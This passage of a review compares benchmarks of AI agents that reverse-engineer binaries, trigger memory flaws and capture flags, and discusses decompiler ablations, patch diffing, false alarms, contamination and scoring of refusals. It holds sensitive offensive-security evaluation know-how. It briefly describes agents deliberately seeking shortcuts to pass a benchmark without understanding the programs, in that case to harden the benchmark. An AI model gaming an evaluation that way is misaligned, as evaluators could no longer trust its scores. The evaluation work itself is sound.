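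The logs give better evidence that the agents didn't depend on the decompiler. They used a disassembler on every puzzle, and on some they never opened the decompiler, though it was available. When they did open it, they mostly used it to get an overview or find where functions and text appeared. They worked out the core of the puzzle from the processor instructions.

Removing the decompiler may still have slowed Claude Code. On the 15 puzzles it solved both ways, it took an average of 15 minutes with the decompiler and 23 without, but three puzzles account for most of the difference. Codex took about 17 minutes either way on the 13 puzzles it solved both times. The researchers also removed radare2, which includes a disassembler and other analysis tools, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the decompiler. The puzzles were also much smaller than most real software, where the overview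 a decompiler gives should be more useful.

### Four weaknesses and a comparison with people

Nishizaka and colleagues also had two people read the logs of failed puzzles and identify what had gone wrong. They found four recurring weaknesses:

- Training bias: the agent expects a familiar pattern and misreads an unusual one.
- Over-trust in observations: it treats a tool's output or its own guess as fact.
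- Context limitation: it loses track of earlier evidence during a long run.
- Plan persistence: it continues with a plan that keeps failing.

One puzzle used a variant of a cipher called XTEA but contained numbers associated with other ciphers. In several runs, the agent identified the wrong cipher and pursued it without success. Another puzzle included a decoy function that never ran, and some agents carefully analysed it and produced a false solution. These agents were using evidence to narrow their search, but the evidence was misleading, so their failures look more like poor analysis than brute force.

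Because the evaluators looked only at failures, we can't tell how often successful agents had the same weaknesses and recovered. The puzzles also differed in many ways besides their decoys. A controlled experiment would remove the decoy from one puzzle, change nothing else in the program and test agents on both versions several times.

The researchers compared the agents' results with the share of competing teams that had solved each puzzle. Puzzles that few teams solved were usually hard for agents too. One exception was a program that concealed a pipe-connecting puzzle, which all the agents solved but only 2.1% of teams did. Agents also did well on hidden versions of other known logic puzzles, probably because they recognised the rules from training.

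On another program, 3.5% of teams succeeded and every agent failed. The program ran WebAssembly, a standard format for portable code, but used scrambled numbers for the instructions. People could find the change by comparing the program with the public source code of the original software. The agents tried to work from the binary alone and assumed the standard numbers still applied.

These solve rates are a rough measure of human ability. Many competitions allow teams to use AI agents, and a team may leave a puzzle unsolved because it spent its time on others.

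### Adding a repaired copy of the program

On 20 CyberBinGym tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex either the flawed binary alone or both that binary and a patched one, in which the developers had repaired the flaw. Comparing the two binaries can reveal what the repair changed, and therefore where the flaw was.

| | Flawed binary only | Both binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the flaw | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
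| Captured the flag | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average cost | $36.59 | $31.42 |

The rise in captured flags from 10% to 25% comes from three tasks. If the patched binary made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time. The rise from 11 to 18 triggered flaws is stronger evidence of an effect, since a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

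But the unchanged reruns cast doubt on both results. Codex averaged about 14 triggered flaws and two captured flags out of 20 in those reruns, well below the 18 and five in this comparison. Wijayadi and colleagues don't say whether the 20 tasks were the same. If they were, the totals fit the possibility that the run in the table was the best of the three. The other two could then have averaged 11.5 triggered flaws and one captured flag, about what Codex achieved without the patched binary. Repeating both conditions three times would test this possibility.

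The logs provide separate evidence that agents used the patch. Wijayadi and colleagues examined all 26 runs that captured a flag in their main evaluation, 20 by Codex and six by Claude Code. In 17 of them, a difference between the two binaries pointed to the flaw the agent then exploited. In one of these, Codex noticed that a function for choosing fonts had changed, found a new length check in the patched version and attacked the older version, which lacked it.

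In another seven runs, the patch influenced the search less directly. For example, Codex found a repaired flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes documents, but judged that the flaw would only leak information. Codex then moved on to another part of the program and found a more useful flaw. In the remaining two runs, the log showed no clear connection between the patch and the successful attack.

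Codex assigned these labels using GPT-5.6, the model that had produced most of the runs, and it looked only at successes. The audit can't show how often a patch misled an agent, or whether an agent would have found the same flaw without the patch. It does help show whether agents used patches for analysis or for brute force, which the success rates can't show. A patched binary could help with brute force by showing which code to test and confirming which crashes the repair prevents. But an agent that understands the repaired flaw, rejects it as too weak and looks for another is using the patch for analysis.

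More information didn't always help. On 50 tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues tested whether agents did better when given a written description of the flaw in addition to both binaries. Codex triggered the flaw on 43 tasks with the description and 45 without it, while Kimi Code, using Kimi K3, did so on 35 with it and 32 without. Differences this small could easily be luck. On one task, Kimi followed the description to the right piece of code and captured the flag for $9.39, whereas without the description it spent $56.30 and failed. With only one run under each condition, we can't tell how much of the saving came from the description.

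## Designing benchmarks in which success requires finding the flaw

Benchmark designers can rule out some explanations for a success before any agent runs, through the programs they choose and the proof they require, though most of these choices are expensive. For instance, requiring a crash that only one flaw can cause leaves less room for luck than accepting any crash.

### An input that crashes only the flawed version

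A crash is weak evidence that an agent found a particular flaw, because a large program may contain many flaws. In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues therefore run each submitted input on two hidden copies of the program, one with the flaw and one with the developers' repair. Both copies contain a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that report memory errors as they happen. The input counts only if the sanitizer reports the expected error in the flawed copy and the repaired copy doesn't fail. On one task, Codex came close to the right problem in an image program, but its final input also crashed the repaired copy, so it didn't count.

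Whether the error is the expected one matters because the two versions often differ by more than the repair. The median difference is 1,003 lines of source code across about 30 files. An input could therefore crash the older version but not the newer one by triggering a different bug that the developers fixed at the same time.

The researchers score exploitation separately. The flawed program also runs as a service on another machine, which holds a newly generated secret flag. An agent must submit the right flag, and the researchers also read the logs and reject any flag that the agent obtained without exploiting a flaw. Each agent made one attempt at each of 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects.

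| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Captured the flag | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

The difference between 88% and 85% could easily be luck, but the difference between 20% and 6% probably isn't, since two equally good agents would show a gap that wide less than 1% of the time.

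Capturing the flag doesn't show that the agent found the intended flaw either. Codex captured the flag on 20 tasks, but on two of them it never submitted a valid input for the intended flaw.

Compiler settings also affect what a captured flag means. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the programs from those 20 tasks with standard protections against memory attacks, and Codex captured only two flags. But they had chosen the tasks because Codex succeeded on them. In the unchanged reruns described earlier, Codex captured a flag again about 29% of the time, so it might have captured about six of the 20 even without the protections.

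### Flaws that fuzzers found first

CyberBinGym takes its tasks from the records of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so fuzzers were the first to find many of these flaws. An agent could therefore find them by trying enough inputs, and its success doesn't rule out that it did so. OSS-Fuzz also supplied small programs that pass an input directly to the code under test, which saves a blind search much of the work of reaching that code. The agents could also use the repaired binary to check their own crashes.

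The agents' choice of tools provides some evidence about how they searched. Only Codex ran the fuzzer AFL, which it did on 34 tasks, after reading the code to learn what a valid input looked like. It captured the flag on six of those tasks (18%) and on 14 of the other 66 (21%), so fuzzing didn't obviously help it exploit flaws. Claude Code triggered 85 flaws without AFL, but it made about 36 tool calls per task to write or run scripts, and a single script can try thousands of inputs.

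A fuzzer with the same budget would be a useful baseline. If an hour on one processor core costs 5 cents, the $28.11 that Codex spent on an average task would pay for about 560 hours of fuzzing. Suppose a fuzzer triggered 50 of the 100 flaws with that budget. At least 38 of Codex's 88 successes would be on flaws the fuzzer missed. Those successes would be much better evidence of analysis than the others.

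In *Veritas*, Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding 20 known flaws in open-source programs, including a fuzzer. The fuzzer, AFL++, a successor to AFL, ran for eight hours on three cores for each flaw and found two. Some of the flaws came from a collection based on OSS-Fuzz, so a flaw that a fuzzer once found may still be hard to find again on a small budget. This budget was very small, about $1.20 per flaw at the same price, and eight hours is well short of the 24 that Klees and colleagues recommend.

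Choosing a benchmark's flaws from fuzzing records can also hide some of an agent's skill. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, so these records contain few flaws that leave the program running normally, such as a missing permission check. An agent that reads code might find such flaws when no amount of ordinary fuzzing would.

### Programs with nothing to find

An agent that reports a flaw in every program will rarely miss one, but it will raise false alarms on clean programs. To measure false alarms, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) included clean programs, on which the agent should report nothing, in BinaryAudit, the benchmark they describe in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. For the other programs, they added backdoors, hidden ways for an attacker to get in, to open-source network software such as web and DNS servers. In most of the tasks with a backdoor,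 the agent must give the address of the function that contains it. The programs often have hundreds or thousands of functions, so a guess would almost never be right.

When the benchmark appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, finding the backdoor 49% of the time. In 28% of the tests on clean programs, models reported problems that didn't exist. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro described how an attacker could run commands through a setting, but the source code treated that setting only as a number.

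The results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* show why a benchmark needs clean programs as well as programs with backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46%. But Gemini raised a false alarm on 17% of clean programs and GPT-5.2-Codex on none. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, an agent with Gemini's rates would raise about 350 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

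A benchmark with only clean programs would reward an agent for doing very little. GPT-5.4 at its standard setting found only 2% of the backdoors, but Quesma lists it as correct every time on a clean copy of the DNS server dnsmasq, after about a minute's work.

Grabowski and colleagues think that a practical detector needs a false alarm rate below 0.001%. An evaluator would need about 300,000 tests on clean programs, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this threshold.

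An agent can find the right code and still miss the flaw in it. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that contained a backdoor in dnsmasq and saw that it ran a command. The real dnsmasq can run scripts, and the model decided that this was the same feature. The command came from a network message that an attacker could send, but the model never checked its source. It missed the backdoor, just as it would have if it had never opened the function. Its general knowledge of the real program seems to have made the backdoor look harmless.

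### Reporting discoveries, false alarms and proofs separately

Lee and colleagues compared their own system, SLYP, with Codex and Claude Code on Windows components with 379 functions that other programs could call. Of these, 64 were vulnerable because two simultaneous requests could make the program use memory it had already released. An agent that reported all 379 functions would find every vulnerable one but also raise 315 false alarms.

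| Agent | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | False alarms | Cases proved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP with GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP with Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |

All of these agents were selective. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt a published static analyser, a program that searches code for patterns associated with this type of flaw. It found at most 35 of the vulnerable functions and raised many false alarms. The analyser provides a baseline for how many flaws fixed rules can find, as a fuzzer does for search by volume.

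A case counted as proved only if a debugger traced a crash on a live Windows machine to the reported code. Codex and Claude Code proved none, but in this set-up they had no way to run a test program on that machine, so their scores aren't evidence that they misunderstood the flaws. Agents given little more than a tool for running test programs there proved between 11 and 14 cases.

Lee and colleagues ran each agent three times and used its best run on each component, so the discovery figures are higher than a user should expect from one run. They built the list of 64 flaws from the agents' own confirmed reports and those of other researchers. A flaw that everyone missed would not be on the list, so SLYP's perfect score doesn't mean it found every flaw. For the proofs, the agents received the names of the vulnerable functions, so 27 of 40 isn't a success rate for both finding and proving a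 flaw.

### Programs no model has seen

Contamination is still possible when a benchmark uses public software. Wijayadi and colleagues removed source code and crash reports from CyberBinGym's tasks and restricted internet access, but a model may have learned about the programs and their flaws in training. They saw no sign of this in the logs they inspected, but a model can recall such information without mentioning it in its reasoning text.

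*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 programs, written from scratch and kept private, to avoid the problem. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code and include games, file compressors and harmless imitations of malware. The researchers compiled most of them in 16 ways, producing 262 binaries. Each binary has six tests of whether the agent understands the program, such as whether it can exactly decode a file in an unknown format. Most of these tests measure the understanding needed to search for security flaws, but don't require the agent to find one.

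GPT-5.6 Sol earned 61.4% of the available credit on average but passed all six tests on only 31.5% of the binaries with a usable result. On the games, it earned more than half the credit but fully solved none. Reading 61.4% as the chance of solving a binary would overstate that chance by nearly a factor of two.

GPT-6 Astra did far better on the binaries for which it had a usable result, but it had many fewer usable results, mainly because its safeguards made it refuse tasks. Spence and colleagues left refusals out, while Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) counts every missing result as zero. The two rules give very different comparisons when applied to the same results.

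| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries with a usable result, of 262 | 254 | 181 |
| Average credit, usable results only | 61.4% | 92.4% |
| Average credit, all 262 | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| Fully solved, usable results only | 31.5% | 82.3% |
| Fully solved, all 262 | 30.5% | 56.9% |

Neither way of scoring refusals isolates ability. Counting them as zero mixes ability with willingness, and leaving them out compares the models on different programs. For example, Astra had no usable results on games. Spence and colleagues also report tests without safeguards or budget limits, in which Astra fully solved 88.0% of binaries per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 55.8%.

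In those tests, Astra solved 99.2% of binaries at least once in four attempts, but only about 73% all four times. On 69 binaries, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Because the same programs appear in several builds, the results also show how much models rely on function and variable names. Removing these names lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71% and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 10% to 15%, but made almost no difference to Astra's. Names help only a model that reads the code, so the weaker models were probably using them as clues. Astra could evidently understand the programs without them.

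### Does recognition make a program easier?

Spence and colleagues tested whether familiar code makes a difference by setting the same compression task for three programs, each compiled in eight ways.

| Program | Fully solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Fully solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost per binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Public compressor with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
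| Private, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

They conclude that a program must be both unfamiliar and large to be a good test. The first row shows that an unfamiliar program can be easy if it is small. The evidence about recognition is weaker, because the full-size private program may also use a more complicated file format than the public compressor. A better comparison would use a private program as complicated as the compressor.

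Writing the benchmark took more than 5,000 hours of expert work. Spence and colleagues also had agents look for ways to pass without understanding the programs. One agent found a hidden feature by searching the binary for readable text, where the developers had left the feature's internal name. They removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. The programs are private, so outsiders can't look for remaining problems of this kind, though they can ask the researchers to test a model.

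### Before and after the training cutoff

An easier way to look for contamination is to compare older flaws with newer ones. Shi and colleagues did this for the harder version of CyberGym-E2E, in which agents find, trigger and repair flaws in source code. They separated flaws disclosed before a model's training cutoff from those disclosed afterwards.

| Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff |
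|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Shi and colleagues treat success before and after the cutoff as indistinguishable. The results for Opus show no sign of contamination, but GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 40%. The percentages and significance tests for GPT-5.2 are consistent with a sample of about 46 newer flaws, of which it solved six. With so few flaws, the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 19 percentage points, nearly all of the model's earlier success rate.

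This comparison is also less sensitive than it could be, because agents often succeeded on a flaw other than the intended one. When Opus 4.5 had a $10 limit, 19.2% of its runs succeeded, but the repair also stopped the crash caused by the intended flaw in only 7.6%. Memory of the intended flaw can't easily explain a success on another one. Comparing only the successes in which the repair stopped the original crash would be a sharper test, but it would leave even fewer successes to compare.

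Even a perfect split between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff wouldn't rule out every kind of contamination. A flaw disclosed last month may be in a program whose source code has been public for years, so the model may know how the program works without knowing about the flaw. Removing that advantage requires testing on programs the model hasn't seen.

### Checking a claim before there is a crash

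Crashes and captured flags come at the end of a search. To check the reasoning that comes before them, Zheng and colleagues recorded, for each of their 20 flaws, where outside data enters the program, how it travels through the code and which operation it makes unsafe. An evaluator can compare an agent's explanation with this path even if the agent never triggers the flaw.

One example comes from a program that reads scientific data files. It reserves 8 × n bytes of memory, where n depends on numbers in the file, and then writes up to n items of 8 bytes each. This is exactly enough space for ordinary values of n, but the program stores the product in 64 bits. If n is 2^61, the product wraps round to zero, and the program starts writing without having reserved any space.

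Claude Code, which had the source code, found this part of the program but rejected the flaw because it decided that the amount of memory and the number of writes would always match. With the recorded path, an evaluator can see that the agent found the right place but overlooked the effect of multiplying by 8.

The recorded paths can also show how much a system narrows its search. Zheng and colleagues' system, Veritas, first uses conventional program analysis to trace data from the input to risky operations. A language model then judges each trace, and agents test the promising ones with a debugger. Following the call graph for four steps captured all the functions on the recorded paths but connected them correctly for only six of the 20 flaws, and it gave an average of 409 functions to read. By tracing data instead, Veritas needed about five functions per path and connected them correctly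 for all 20 flaws.

Veritas found 18 of the 20 flaws by analyzing stripped binaries, while Claude Code found seven and Codex found five by analyzing source code. But Veritas also relied on checking many suspected flaws. It produced 623 of them on seven program versions that had nine known flaws in total. At an average of $1.79 each, the checks cost about $1,100, or $124 per known flaw. They raised no false alarms.

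The benchmark probably favours Veritas somewhat. Zheng and colleagues chose flaws whose paths they could verify in the binary, and they compiled the programs without optimisation, which leaves the machine code closer to the source. They also counted other systems' reports as false alarms if the reports didn't match a known flaw. Some of those reports may have been correct, since agents in CyberGym-E2E often found real flaws other than the intended ones.

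### Choices and their costs

None of these benchmarks combines all of the design choices, and the cost of each one helps to explain why.

| Design choice | False inference it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs on flawed and repaired versions | Any crash means the agent found the intended flaw | Two working builds of every program, and no credit for other real flaws |
| Score triggering and exploitation separately | An agent that captured no flag found nothing | A second test and a live service for each task |
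| Read the logs of successful runs | A correct flag proves that the agent exploited a flaw | Expert time for every success |
| Give a fuzzer or static analyser the same task | Success shows an ability that simpler tools lack | Computing time and set-up for every program |
| Include clean programs and ask for the flaw's location | An agent that reports many flaws is good at finding them | A very large number of clean tests to measure a low false-alarm rate |
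| Write private programs | Success on familiar software shows that the agent can analyse unfamiliar software | More than 5,000 expert hours for 19 programs, which outsiders can't inspect |
| Compare flaws disclosed before and after the training cutoff | Success on older flaws owes nothing to memory | Few recent flaws, so the comparison can miss large effects |
| Record the path from input to flaw | An agent that caused no crash understood nothing | About two days of expert work per flaw |
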